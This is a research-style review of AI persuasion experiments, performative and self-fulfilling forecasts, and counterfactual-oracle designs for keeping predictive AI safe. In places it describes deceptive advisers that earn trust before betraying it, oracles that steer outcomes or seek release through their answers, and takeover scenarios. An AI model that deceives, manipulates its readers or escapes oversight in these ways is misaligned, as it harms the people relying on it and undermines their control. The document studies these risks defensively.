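Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, measured how people respond to a one-bit answer. They recruited 1,192 Americans online and asked each to rate 20 statements, either news headlines or trivia, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, the participant saw feedback from an AI system and could revise the rating. A random half saw only a verdict, such as "This is FALSE". The others also saw a short reason, which the researchers had generated with GPT-3, a language model now several generations old. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

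A wrong verdict with no reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, or 18% of the scale's range. Adding a false reason raised it by another 0.32 points, so the verdict alone produced about 70% of the total effect.

For true headlines, the researchers report that the verdict lowered belief by 1.72 points and the reason lowered it by a further 0.72. In a regression of this form, these figures may be differences from the effect on false headlines, in which case belief in true headlines fell by about 1.0 and then another 0.4. Either way, the verdict accounts for about 70% of the total fall.

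The feedback was wrong half the time, so a verdict carried no information about whether a headline was true. A reader in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model would know this and ignore the verdicts, but the participants learned only afterwards that some of the feedback was deceptive. The ceiling p / T doesn't hold for readers like these, who trust an answer without knowing how often it is right.

Neither reasoning skill nor knowledge gave much protection. People who did well on a test of careful thinking moved about as far as the others. People who rated themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a false reason. Participants who trusted the AI more also moved further towards its false verdicts, and adding a reason didn't significantly change this. However, the researchers measured trust after the task, so some participants may have reported more trust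 because the AI had already convinced them.

A reason gives the reader something to check. When the reason didn't logically support the verdict, people were less inclined to believe false headlines. A predictor that returns only a verdict or a number can't give readers a false argument, but it also gives them no reasoning to check.

The study's printed example of a trivia item lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and gives "bright orange" as the deceptive explanation. Flight recorders are in fact bright orange. This error doesn't affect the results above, which come from the headlines, but it gives some reason to be careful with the trivia half.

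### Conversation against a fixed message

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

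Some participants read a fixed 200-word message instead of having a conversation. Conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points (41%) further than its fixed message did, and conversations with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. Those figures imply that the fixed messages moved people about seven points and the conversations about ten, so roughly two-thirds of the effect remained when the AI couldn't reply to the reader.

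One of their methods directly tests steering. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies, and a second model picked the one it expected to change the person's mind most. Choosing among 12 options takes 3.6 bits. Selecting replies this way raised the effect of a small open model from about six points to nine. It added only about 0.6 points for models from the leading companies, possibly because their 12 replies were too alike for the choice to matter. The options in a predictor's list can differ far more, since they can be opposites such as "yes" and "no".

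Giving the AI information about the person added less than half a point on average. Judging by these models, hiding the reader's identity from a predictor is unlikely to reduce its influence much.

The number of factual claims in a conversation best predicted how persuasive it was. Each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points. Prompting the models to supply facts and evidence worked better than prompting them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

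### What shorter messages cost the persuader

A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect of requiring the AI to be brief. It compared AI systems with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared in advance and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

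The second of the four studies limited the AI to human length and speed. Its replies fell from 294 words to about 55, and it waited about 92 seconds before each. Compared with a neutral chat, its effect fell by 4.2 points from about 13.9, so it kept around 70%. It only tied with debaters who had practised against it, whose effect was 9.7 points. Because length and speed changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

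| Comparison | Wider output | Narrower output | Share of the effect kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026: replies of 294 words against 55 words at human speed | 13.9 points | 9.7 points | 70% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025: conversation against a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 10.1 points | 7.2 points | 71% |
| The same comparison, GPT-4.5 | 10.5 points | 6.9 points | 66% |
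| Danry and colleagues: false verdict with a reason against the verdict alone, false headlines | 1.03 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.71 | 69% |

The percentages are probably similar by coincidence, because the experiments measured different things in different people. Multiplying them would not give a reliable estimate of the effect of a bare number. In all of the experiments, though, large cuts in the output removed only about a third of the influence.

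The number of claims again predicted persuasion. The restriction cut the AI's factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders had made things up.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline is less reassuring for a predictor than for a political campaign, because a doctor or an investor may act within minutes of reading an answer.

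Word count is a poor guide to how much a short text can influence its reader. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI conversations that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, an instruction to be as short as possible cut the AI's words by 52% but its claims by only about a third. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested even shorter texts, product recommendations of around 30 words. Wording that stressed a benefit or mentioned what other people choose shifted shoppers towards sustainable options, while differences in length had no detectable effect. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) found longer answers no more persuasive than shorter ones, but length varied along with the features being tested, so the study couldn't isolate its effect.

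The reader of a prediction can also be another program. *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) found that longer arguments were generally more persuasive when one AI agent tried to change another's answer. A predictor can't persuade this way if the scaffold passes only its number to the next program.

### What this implies for a bare probability

None of these experiments tested a probability by itself. The bare verdict in Danry and colleagues' study comes closest, but "This is TRUE" sounds more certain than a probability such as 55%.

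The evidence supports two predictions. If factual claims are what persuade people, a number should have little effect, because it is a single claim with no support. If people defer to a source that they assume knows better, a number could have a large effect. Both predictions may be right, for different subjects. People in the political experiments already had opinions that the AI had to argue them out of. People judging an unfamiliar headline had little to go on, and a single word from a supposed fact-checker changed their judgments a lot.

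The questions people would ask a predictor, such as whether a drug works or whether a program hides a back door, are more like the headlines. For these, the cautious assumption is that a bare number has most of the influence of a number with an explanation. Its influence would probably grow over time, because an accurate predictor earns trust, and people may not notice it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) examined 140,000 prompts donated by 52 chatbot users and found that people increasingly let chatbots make personal judgements for them, and underestimated how often they did so.

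### Dishonest advisers in chess

A predictor can exploit the trust it has earned. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2021) proposes studying this with chess, where machines already play far better than people. A player would get advice from an AI whose goal is either to help them win or to make them lose. The player would know the probability of each, but not which adviser they had.

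The researchers suggest varying what the adviser may send, from one move to several moves to moves with reasons. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so naming one takes roughly five bits. To check whether the player listens, the organisers could have them choose a move first, then keep it or switch to one the adviser suggested. The researchers would also look for how low the chance of an honest adviser must fall before players do best to ignore the adviser. A threshold of 40% would be a worse result for oracles than one of 20%.

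A dishonest adviser has to suggest moves that look good and turn out badly later, because the player would soon stop listening if the moves were obviously bad. This takes some understanding of how people think about chess. An honest adviser has a problem too, since the best move may look strange and a dishonest adviser could copy anything it says to win trust.

A simpler game in the same paper shows when a good record is evidence of honesty. A player opens two doors, one after the other. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Before each choice, an adviser suggests a door. If honest advisers are common enough, the player should follow the first suggestion. If it leads to the great prize, the adviser must be honest, because a dishonest one would never give that prize away. The player can then safely follow the second suggestion too.

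The researchers then add a trap whose harm far outweighs the benefit of the great prize. It goes off only if the player opens its door second. A dishonest adviser will now let the player win the great prize in the first round to earn trust for the second, so a good first answer no longer shows that the adviser is honest.

The first reason a single number can move its reader is the predictor's record of accurate forecasts. That record is good evidence for trusting the number if the predictor will never influence anything that matters more than the forecasts it has already got right. This condition fails when someone plans to use a predictor on small questions first and large ones later, so the early record should count for less.

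### An experiment that would test the number alone

An experiment on bare probabilities would need to give every advised group equally accurate forecasts, so that only the form of the answer differs. Participants could judge whether events will happen within the next few weeks, since nobody can look up the answers. One group would get no advice. The second would get only a whole-number percentage, the third the same percentage with a short explanation, and the fourth the same percentage and a conversation about it.

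The researchers would then split each of the three advised groups in two. One half would see the predictor's honest estimates. The other half would see calibrated numbers chosen by the prosecutor's method to push people towards a particular decision, such as buying insurance. Any explanation or conversation would support the number shown. Everyone would first see the predictor's record on earlier questions, since real users would know it.

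The experiment would measure the weight people give the advice, which is the change in their estimate divided by the distance between their first estimate and the predictor's. Someone who starts at 40%, sees 80% and moves to 60% gives it a weight of 0.5. The experiment would also measure steering, the extra share of people who buy the insurance when the predictor is trying to get them to buy it. If individual estimates vary with a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a difference of three points takes about 1,100 people per group, or 7,700 for all seven groups, a tenth of the number in the 2025 study of political conversations.

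The ceiling p / T would serve as a benchmark. Suppose participants know that the event happens in 30% of cases and that the insurance is worth buying only when the probability is above 50%. A calibrated predictor could then get correct reasoners to buy it in at most 60% of cases. If people who saw only a percentage bought it more often than that, the number would have moved them further than it could move someone who reasons correctly, and restricting the output format would not be enough to protect them.

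## Forecasts that change the thing they forecast

A forecast can come true because of how its readers respond to it. If a trusted predictor announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. Comparing the forecast with the outcome would then reveal no error.

A self-consistent forecast is one that is still correct after people have read it and reacted. Some events have more than one self-consistent forecast, in which case whoever picks the forecast also picks the outcome.

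### A bank with three correct forecasts

Suppose a predictor publishes a probability q that a certain bank will fail this month. If q is below 0.2, customers stay calm and the true chance of failure is 5%. If q is above 0.5, they rush to withdraw and the true chance is 95%. In between, the true chance rises in a straight line, three points for every point of the forecast:

f(q) = 0.05 + 3 × (q − 0.2),

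where f(q) is the chance of failure once q is public. A forecast is self-consistent when f(q) = q. Publishing 0.05 keeps customers calm, so the chance stays at 0.05. Publishing 0.95 starts a run that makes the chance 0.95. On the sloping part, 0.05 + 3q − 0.6 = q gives 2q = 0.55, so q = 0.275 is also self-consistent.

| Published forecast | True chance of failure | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
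| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0475 |
| 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.199 |
| 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.290 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |

A correct forecast of p has an expected squared error of p × (1 − p), which is the same for 0.05 and 0.95. No other forecast does better, so a predictor scored this way has no reason to choose the safe bank over the failed one. The two forecasts also tie under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

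A small change in the numbers would also break the tie. If a run ruined the bank 97% of the time, a forecast of 0.97 would have an expected error of 0.029, against 0.0475 for the calm forecast. A predictor that maximised accuracy would then forecast the failure, only because a bank in a panic is easier to predict than a healthy one.

Restricting a predictor to short answers doesn't stop its forecasts from affecting the outcome. If people ask it whether a bank will fail and allow only "yes" or "no", "yes" causes a run and "no" prevents one, so either answer will probably prove right.

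### Performative prediction

Fornasiere and colleagues list older names for this idea, including self-fulfilling prophecies in sociology, reflexivity in economics and Goodhart's law in policy. Machine learning researchers took it up late because their standard methods assume that a model's predictions don't change the data. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave a general theory of performative predictions, meaning predictions that influence their own targets.

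In this framework, deploying a model changes the data that arrive afterwards. A model is performatively stable if no other model would better fit the data that its deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower error when each is tested on the data its own deployment produces. All three of the bank's self-consistent forecasts are stable, but only 0.05 and 0.95 are optimal.

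In their 2023 review *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways a model can reduce its error. It can learn, by fitting the world as it is more closely, or steer, by moving the world to a state that is easier to fit. A low error rate doesn't show which happened.

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues work out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model with nearly the lowest possible loss. The bank example shows what can happen when people react strongly to a forecast. Suppose that each month the predictor publishes the failure rate that its previous forecast caused. Starting from 27%, it publishes 26%, 23%, 14% and then 5%, where it stays. Starting from 28%, it publishes 29%, 32%, 41%, 68% and then 95%. A one-point difference in the first forecast determines whether the bank ends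 up likely to survive or likely to fail, although the procedure rewards neither outcome.

If raising the forecast by one percentage point always moved the true chance by less than a point, there would be only one self-consistent forecast, and the monthly corrections would converge to it from any starting point. With stronger reactions, convergence doesn't show that the result is good. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to stable models. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives a case in which methods that seek a stable model converge to the worst one available, once the model's own effects are counted.

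Checking forecasts against outcomes may not reveal the influence either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build predictors that shape the data even though no efficient test can tell their predictions apart from the true outcomes.

### Shading a forecast to make the event easier

A proper scoring rule, such as squared error, gives a forecaster its best expected score when it reports what it believes. This guarantee depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. Most work on scoring rules makes this assumption without comment, but *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of it to McCarthy in 1956.

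Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped that assumption and found that the best-scoring forecast is usually not self-consistent. For example, suppose lenders read a forecast of whether a company will default. The only self-consistent forecast is 20%, and each point above or below it moves the true chance by a fifth of a point in the same direction. An honest 20% has an expected squared error of 0.16. If the predictor publishes 10% instead, lenders relax a little and the true chance falls to 18%. Understating the risk by eight points adds 0.0064 to the expected error, but an event with an 18% chance is easier to predict than one with a 20% chance, so the total falls to 0.154. No other forecast scores better, so a predictor trained on this score would tell lenders 10% while estimating the true chance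 at 18%.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule (one whose expected score is highest only for an honest report) fails in some case like this, where the forecast has weak influence and only one forecast is self-consistent. Under fairly mild assumptions about how people's reactions vary, a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent.

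They also give a bank-run example, with self-consistent forecasts at 10%, 60% and 90%. Unlike in the bank example above, the chance of a run still changes a little with the forecast near the two ends. Under their formula, the forecast with the best expected squared-error score is 100%, which leads to a run 94.6% of the time. The predictor would both cause the run and overstate its probability.

There is a partial remedy for yes-or-no events. If people know a limit on how strongly forecasts can influence the event, they can design a score whose best forecast is as close to self-consistent as they like. But the score still favours either the highest or the lowest self-consistent forecast, so the forecast for the bank would be an extreme one. The score also rewards accuracy exponentially more in some parts of the probability scale than in others. The researchers compare this with paying a human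 expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. The researchers simulated 948 random worlds with five outcomes each, and the straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10. These were toy worlds with linear reactions, so the figure is weak evidence about real banks or markets, but it suggests that the errors need not be tiny. For yes-or-no predictions, *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model that includes audits.

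LawZero's consequence-invariant training is meant to remove the network's incentive to distort its forecasts. Even without that incentive, the network needs a way to choose between forecasts when several would each come true if made.

### An objective that leaves the choice open

Rubi and Johannes argue in *Underspecification of Oracle AI* that ordinary training doesn't determine whether an oracle will account for the effects of its own answers. They consider an oracle that learns from historical data, which contain no case where its own answer changed the outcome. It might learn to predict the world as it will be after people read its answer, the world as it would be if it gave no answer, or the world as it would be if some other system gave the answer. All of these fit the historical data equally well, and their predictions differ only once people start using the oracle.

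In the bank example, the objective doesn't specify whether the oracle should forecast the world with or without the announcement. If the oracle forecasts the world with the announcement, the objective also doesn't determine which self-consistent forecast it should give.

An oracle that took its own influence into account might choose whichever forecast makes the world most predictable. Rubi and Johannes fear that the most predictable worlds are ones where humans are dead or under the control of a hostile AI. Such a world is far more extreme than a bank run and requires a system able to bring it about, but the incentive is the same one that favours forecasting a bank's failure when a run would cause it 97% of the time.

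Rubi and Johannes would prefer a "consequence-blind" oracle, one that ignores any connection between its answer and the world it is predicting. They think such an oracle is unlikely to arise by default and don't know how to train one reliably. Even a consequence-blind oracle may have information that people will consult a system like itself. It may then try to predict that system's answer, which depends on that system's prediction of another copy, and so on. To stop this regress, they suggest replacing the copy with a simple stand-in that gives fixed probabilities.

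The stand-in then has a large effect on the real chance of failure. If it is 10%, the oracle predicts that customers will stay calm and publishes a 5% chance of failure, which proves accurate. If it is 40%, the oracle publishes a 65% chance, and the real chance rises to 95%.

### Do published probabilities change what people do?

The best-known evidence comes from American elections. One researcher who studied the effect recalled for Good Authority that forecasters gave Hillary Clinton between a 70% and a 99% chance of winning the 2016 presidential election. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2021) studied whether such forecasts affect people's certainty about the outcome and whether they vote.

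In one experiment, a nationally representative sample read about a hypothetical race. Some participants saw a candidate's probability of winning, and others saw the equivalent forecast as a share of the vote with a margin of error. Messing reports in *Projecting Confidence*, his own account of the experiment, that participants who saw the probability were substantially more certain who would win, with p-values below one in a hundred billion.

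He suggests that part of the explanation is that even a small expected lead in votes can give a candidate a high probability of winning. A candidate forecast to get 52% of the vote, give or take three points, has about a 90% chance of winning. Someone used to reading vote shares may mistake that 90% for a forecast of a landslide.

The researchers then used a behavioural economic game to test whether forecasts affect the decision to vote. Participants voted less when the forecast was very high or very low, according to the Pew Research Center, where Messing worked at the time.

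These experiments come closer to testing the effect of a bare number than the studies of AI verdicts and conversations do, since both groups in the first experiment got equivalent information in different forms. Giving that information as a probability was enough to change what people believed. It is less clear whether this changes real elections, because a game simplifies voting, and lower turnout can change the winner only if one side loses more votes than the other. A forecast becomes less likely to come true if the favourite's supporters grow complacent, and more likely if the underdog's supporters give up.

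The researchers concede in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, republished on R-bloggers, that they can't say whether forecasts were decisive in 2016. Another reply, from a participant in the discussion under *about those claims that the election forecasts hurt the democrats in november* (2021) on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, is that the effect depends on the type of election. He argued that polls can feed back into primaries, where voters choose among many similar candidates without party labels, but expected much less of this in a general election between two opposing parties.

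*Why are we making probabilistic election forecasts?* (2024), on the same blog, discusses a paper by Justin Grimmer, Dean Knox and Westwood, who argue that presidential elections are too rare to judge forecasters by their records. Distinguishing a forecaster whose favourites win 70% of the time from one whose favourites win 90% takes roughly 25 elections, or a century. Estimating how forecasts shift the result would take even longer.

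### Asking questions the answer cannot affect

The simplest precaution is to ask questions whose correct answers don't depend on whether anyone knows them, as Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend. For example, what the predictor publishes doesn't affect whether a molecule binds to a protein or whether a program already contains a back door. But restricting the predictor to such questions rules out many of the forecasts people most want, including those about bank failures, share prices and epidemics.

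Rewording the question makes some of these forecasts usable. Suppose a guardrail uses the question "Will this action cause harm?" and a program blocks every action with a risk of 1% or more. If the forecast is 30%, the program blocks the action, so no harm follows and the forecast was wrong. If the question is instead "How likely is harm if the program runs this action?", blocking the action no longer makes the answer wrong. But nobody learns what a blocked action would have done, so those answers go unchecked.

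A counterfactual oracle avoids this circularity differently, by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer, which may differ from what happens when people do read it.

### Top answer preserving questions

Some questions are safe even though the answer has an effect. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question "top answer preserving" if the best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks. To define this, they add a blank answer ∅ to the list L of permitted answers. For an oracle with reward R, the condition is

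argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where argmax picks the answer o′ with the highest expected reward. The left side is the best answer if the oracle stays silent, and the right side is the best answer when people hear it.

Suppose the oracle must name the share that will rise most next week. Without an announcement, share A would rise 4%, B 3% and C 1%. If naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise, naming B would lift it only to 3.5%, still below A's 4%. A rises most whichever share the oracle names, so the question is top answer preserving. If naming a share adds two points, B would rise 5% when named and overtake A. The oracle could then make either A or B rise most by naming it, so the question is not top answer preserving.

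The test requires someone to estimate both the gap between the leading answers and how far an announcement would push the outcome. That push probably grows as people come to trust the oracle, so a question that passes this year could fail next year. Passing the test also protects only a choice from a list, not a numerical forecast. In the first case above, the oracle names the right share, but a forecast that A would rise 4% would be wrong because the announcement pushes the rise to 4.5%.

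### Asking what each announcement would do

Bengio and colleagues keep the difficult questions but leave the choice of answer to the scaffold, which looks for a number q that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(published answer = q)).

The right side is the network's estimate after allowing for the effect of the scaffold publishing q. The condition holds when that estimate is also q.

The "do" marks an intervention. Given only that a careful predictor had published 95%, the network might infer that the bank had made bad loans. Under "do", it has to assume that the scaffold simply set the number to 95%. The announcement can then frighten customers tomorrow, but it can't be evidence about last year's loans. Bengio and colleagues require that such an intervention change only the network's estimates of the future.

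Fornasiere and colleagues write that the training questions have the form "what would be the probability of event Y if you were to output q?" and that getting accurate answers to them is an open problem. One suggestion in the 2026 paper is to set up small, deliberate cases where a forecast influences an outcome and include the results in the training data. It is unknown how well lessons from such cases carry over to a bank run.

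If the bank forecast must be a whole percentage, the scaffold would ask 101 questions, one for each possible announcement. The answer equals the announcement only at 5% and 95%, and is off by one point at 27% and 28%. Bengio and colleagues would allow the scaffold's audited rule to prefer the forecast with the lower predicted harm, which here is 5%.

Fornasiere and colleagues also mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the forecast that commits least about the future. If that means the least certain forecast, the rule works badly here. The exact matches, 5% and 95%, are equally certain, so the rule can't choose between them. If near matches count, it selects 28%, which leaves the bank with a 29% chance of failing.

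Rubi and Johannes object that choosing the forecast that is better for humanity brings back the problem of specifying good goals for an AI, which oracles were supposed to avoid. This seems a minor problem in the bank example, since the rule only has to prefer a solvent bank to a failed one. It is more serious when many forecasts would come true. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a value moves one step up or down at each turn, and any forecast between 25% and 75% is correct once published. In whole percentages, that leaves 51 correct answers, or about 5.7 bits per turn, and whoever picks among them can influence where the value drifts.

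They show that if a network treats up and down alike, it can't use this freedom to drive the value towards, say, +10 from both sides, because any pull towards +10 comes with an equal pull towards −10. It could still hold the value near zero, where the two pulls balance. This limit doesn't apply to the scaffold, so a badly written rule there could steer the value anywhere.

When no forecast is self-consistent, the scaffold can publish the one that comes closest. For example, suppose the guardrail with the 1% threshold and the badly worded question is applied to an action that would cause harm 30% of the time. A forecast of 0% lets the action run and misses by 30 points. A forecast of 1% blocks the action, so the harm never happens and the forecast misses by one point. The scaffold therefore publishes 1%.

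The closest forecast can also be the wrong one to publish. Suppose a town evacuates if the published chance that someone will die in a flood is at least 50%. The true chance is 5% if the town evacuates and 60% if it stays. Publishing 49% misses by 11 points and publishing 50% misses by 45, so under a rule based only on accuracy, the predictor would publish 49% and nobody would leave. The scaffold's check for harm wouldn't prevent this, because it compares publishing with silence, and the town would also stay if nothing were published. The people who run the predictor would do better to ask for two probabilities, one if the town evacuates and one if it doesn't. The answers, 5% and 60%, would both remain correct after the town read them.

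## Scoring the predictor only on answers nobody reads

When people act on a forecast, their reaction can affect the outcome used to score it. Armstrong and O'Rourke avoid this by scoring only forecasts that nobody has read. Their counterfactual oracle answers every question, but on a few occasions, which it can't predict, a program hides the answer and later compares it with what happened. The oracle can earn a reward only on those occasions.

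### One question, step by step

Suppose people want to know a company's share price three months from now. Call that price F.

1. People ask the question, and the oracle writes an answer, o.
2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke call a hidden answer an erasure, and write E for the event. They say only that its probability, here ε, should be small.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of 0 and shuts down. Only then do people read o.
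4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads o. A program stores it, waits three months, looks up the price in a source that people chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

The reward is therefore

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if there was an erasure and 0 if not, and S is the score for answering o when the true value is F.

The shutdown in step 3 has to come before anyone reads the answer. Under *Oracle paper*, a commenter asked why the oracle wouldn't answer every question with a message that gets it released, since somebody would eventually read one. Armstrong replied that the episode ends before anyone reads the answer, so an oracle that cares only about the current episode gains nothing from a release.

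The draw in step 2 has to be unpredictable. If the oracle could predict that people would read its answer, any answer would score 0, and the reward would no longer favour the truth over a threat. The answers people read are honest only because the oracle can't distinguish them from the ones a program will score. For the same reason, no question can be exempt from the draw. A hospital might want to guarantee an answer in emergencies, but an oracle that could detect an emergency would then have no incentive to answer accurately.

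Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, describes the design as online supervised learning, which is ordinary training on labelled examples, except that a random draw picks the examples after the system has answered. Developers usually collect data, train a system and then deploy it. Paul Christiano points out in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that such systems fail when the world changes or when a pattern in the training data doesn't hold elsewhere. A system trained on a random sample of live questions can't do well on the sample and badly on the rest, except by luck.

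### Why the best answer is the unread average

S is a proper scoring rule, so the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting the expected value of F. The counterfactual oracle gets zero reward when someone reads its answer, so its expected reward is ε times its expected score when nobody does. Since ε only multiplies the score, it doesn't affect which answer is best.

Take minus the squared error as the score, and let m = E(F | E) be the average value of F when nobody reads the answer. For any answer o,

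E((F − o)² | E) = E((F − m)² | E) + (m − o)².

The first term on the right is the spread of F, and the second is the extra error from answering o instead of m. Because nobody reads o, neither F nor m depends on it, so the oracle can reduce its error only by bringing o closer to m. The best answer is o = E(F | E). If the share price is equally likely to be 40 or 60 when nobody reads the forecast, answering 50 gives an expected squared error of 100 and answering 55 gives 125.

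If people read the answer, both terms can change with o, which is how an oracle could gain by forecasting a bank run.

Squared error belongs to a larger family of proper scoring rules. For any smooth function g that curves upwards, Armstrong and O'Rourke define

S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) × g′(o),

where g′ is the slope of g. On average, the score equals the height at m of the straight line that touches the curve at o. Such a line always lies below an upward-curving graph except where it touches, so the average score is highest when o = m. With g(o) = o², the formula gives F² − (F − o)², which is minus the squared error plus a term the oracle can't influence.

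That extra term matters when the oracle also chooses what to forecast. Suppose people ask which outcome is most likely and how probable it is. Under plain squared error, an oracle that names an outcome with a 60% chance has an expected error of 0.24, but it can reduce that to 0.0099 by naming one with a 1% chance, so it would name something absurd and correctly call it unlikely. With the F² term included, the expected score for an honest probability p is p², so the 60% outcome scores 0.36 and the 1% outcome scores 0.0001. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require g to be increasing for such questions.

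One erasure can also cover several questions, in which case the oracle earns the sum of its scores.

### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units. It had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody read the forecast, company i earned 26 − i, so profits ran from 25 down to 0. When the public read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast profit.

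Company 20 earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast. The trained oracle forecasts 6, investors read it, and the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The self-consistent forecast solves q = 4.2 + 0.6q, which gives 10.5.

The researchers plotted two error curves against the number of erasures, the only events the network learned from. The error on hidden answers fell to zero, but the error on published answers did not, because the oracle was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw its forecast. By their formula, when a forecast is published, a perfectly trained oracle misses the actual profit by 30% of what the profit would have been had nobody read it. Averaged over the 26 companies, the squared error is about 19, so a typical miss is more than 4.

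If the oracle learned from published answers instead, its forecast for company 20 would climb from 6 towards 10.5, much as the monthly forecasts for the bank drifted to a self-consistent one. Its forecasts would end up perfectly accurate, but only because they had raised the profit by 75%.

The network had only 26 numbers to memorise and could not manipulate anyone, so the experiment illustrates what the reward trains a network to do but gives little evidence about how a capable system would behave.

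### What unread scoring costs

Readers get an accurate forecast of what would have happened without the forecast. Suppose the bank in the earlier example has a 30% chance of failing if no forecast appears. The oracle publishes 30%, customers grow nervous, and the chance rises to 35%. Later training doesn't correct the difference, because the oracle is never scored on published answers.

People sometimes want to know what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask about future risks hope the warning will prevent them. In the flood example, a counterfactual oracle would publish 60%, the risk if nobody hears a forecast, and the town would evacuate.

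Every question also needs a check that a program can carry out. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after every erasure and the result reaches the scoring program. A hospital that asks about a hundred treatments with an erasure rate of 1% will run one trial on average, but it must be ready to run any of the hundred. Questions whose answers only a person can judge are much harder to score this way.

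The source of the outcomes must also be trustworthy. Dai worries that an oracle might predict that a hostile AI or government will one day control its training data, and give answers that favour that AI or government. Questions that resolve within days leave less time for such a takeover than questions that resolve in ten years.

Finally, people can't look at the hidden answers, even later, because the derivation requires that o never influences F.

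### Choosing the erasure rate

If a network needs 5,000 scored answers to become accurate and the erasure rate is 1%, people have to ask 500,000 questions. At a thousand questions a day, that takes 500 days, and people would read 495,000 answers from a network that was still learning. At a rate of 50%, the same network would need only 10,000 questions. It makes sense to start with a high rate and lower it later, because early answers aren't very useful and people lose little when they are hidden.

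For a system in regular use, designers can balance the cost of hiding answers against the cost of errors. Suppose people ask N questions a year, and each erasure costs a, counting both the missing answer and the check. Suppose also that a network trained on one year's n scored answers serves the following year, and that its remaining errors cost b / n per answer. (The error of a simple average falls in this way, but large networks often improve more slowly.) Since n = εN, the yearly cost per question is

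ε × a + b / (ε × N),

and it is lowest when ε = √(b / (aN)).

For example, suppose N is 100,000, a is £100, and 1,000 scored answers bring the cost of errors down to £1 per answer, so b is 1,000. The best rate is then 1%. Erasures cost £1 per question on average and errors cost another £1, so the total is £2. At either 0.5% or 2%, the total is £2.50. With a million questions, the best rate falls to about 0.3%. If there are 100,000 questions but an erasure costs £10,000, because a patient goes without advice, the best rate is 0.1%, and the network learns from only 100 answers a year.

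The losses from errors and erasures are always equal at the best rate, so designers who can't estimate b in advance can still adjust the rate. If errors cause more loss than erasures, designers should raise it.

The rate also limits how quickly anyone notices that the world has changed. At 1% and a thousand questions a day, ten scored answers arrive each day, so collecting the hundred or so outcomes needed to detect a ten-point error takes ten days, plus the time the questions take to resolve. Dai warns that an oracle built with current methods might perform very badly while it adjusts, possibly in a harmful way.

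### Asking again after an erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke say that when a program hides a predictor's answer, people must not ask another predictor instead. The first predictor would take this into account and forecast a world in which people read the second predictor's answer.

In the company example, suppose people who get no answer from the first oracle turn to a second, whose forecast assumes nobody will ask a third. The second oracle forecasts 6. If people read that, the company earns 7.8, so the first oracle's best forecast is about 7.8. If there is a third oracle to turn to, the first one forecasts about 8.9. As more oracles are added, the first one's forecast approaches 10.5, the self-fulfilling number that erasure was meant to prevent.

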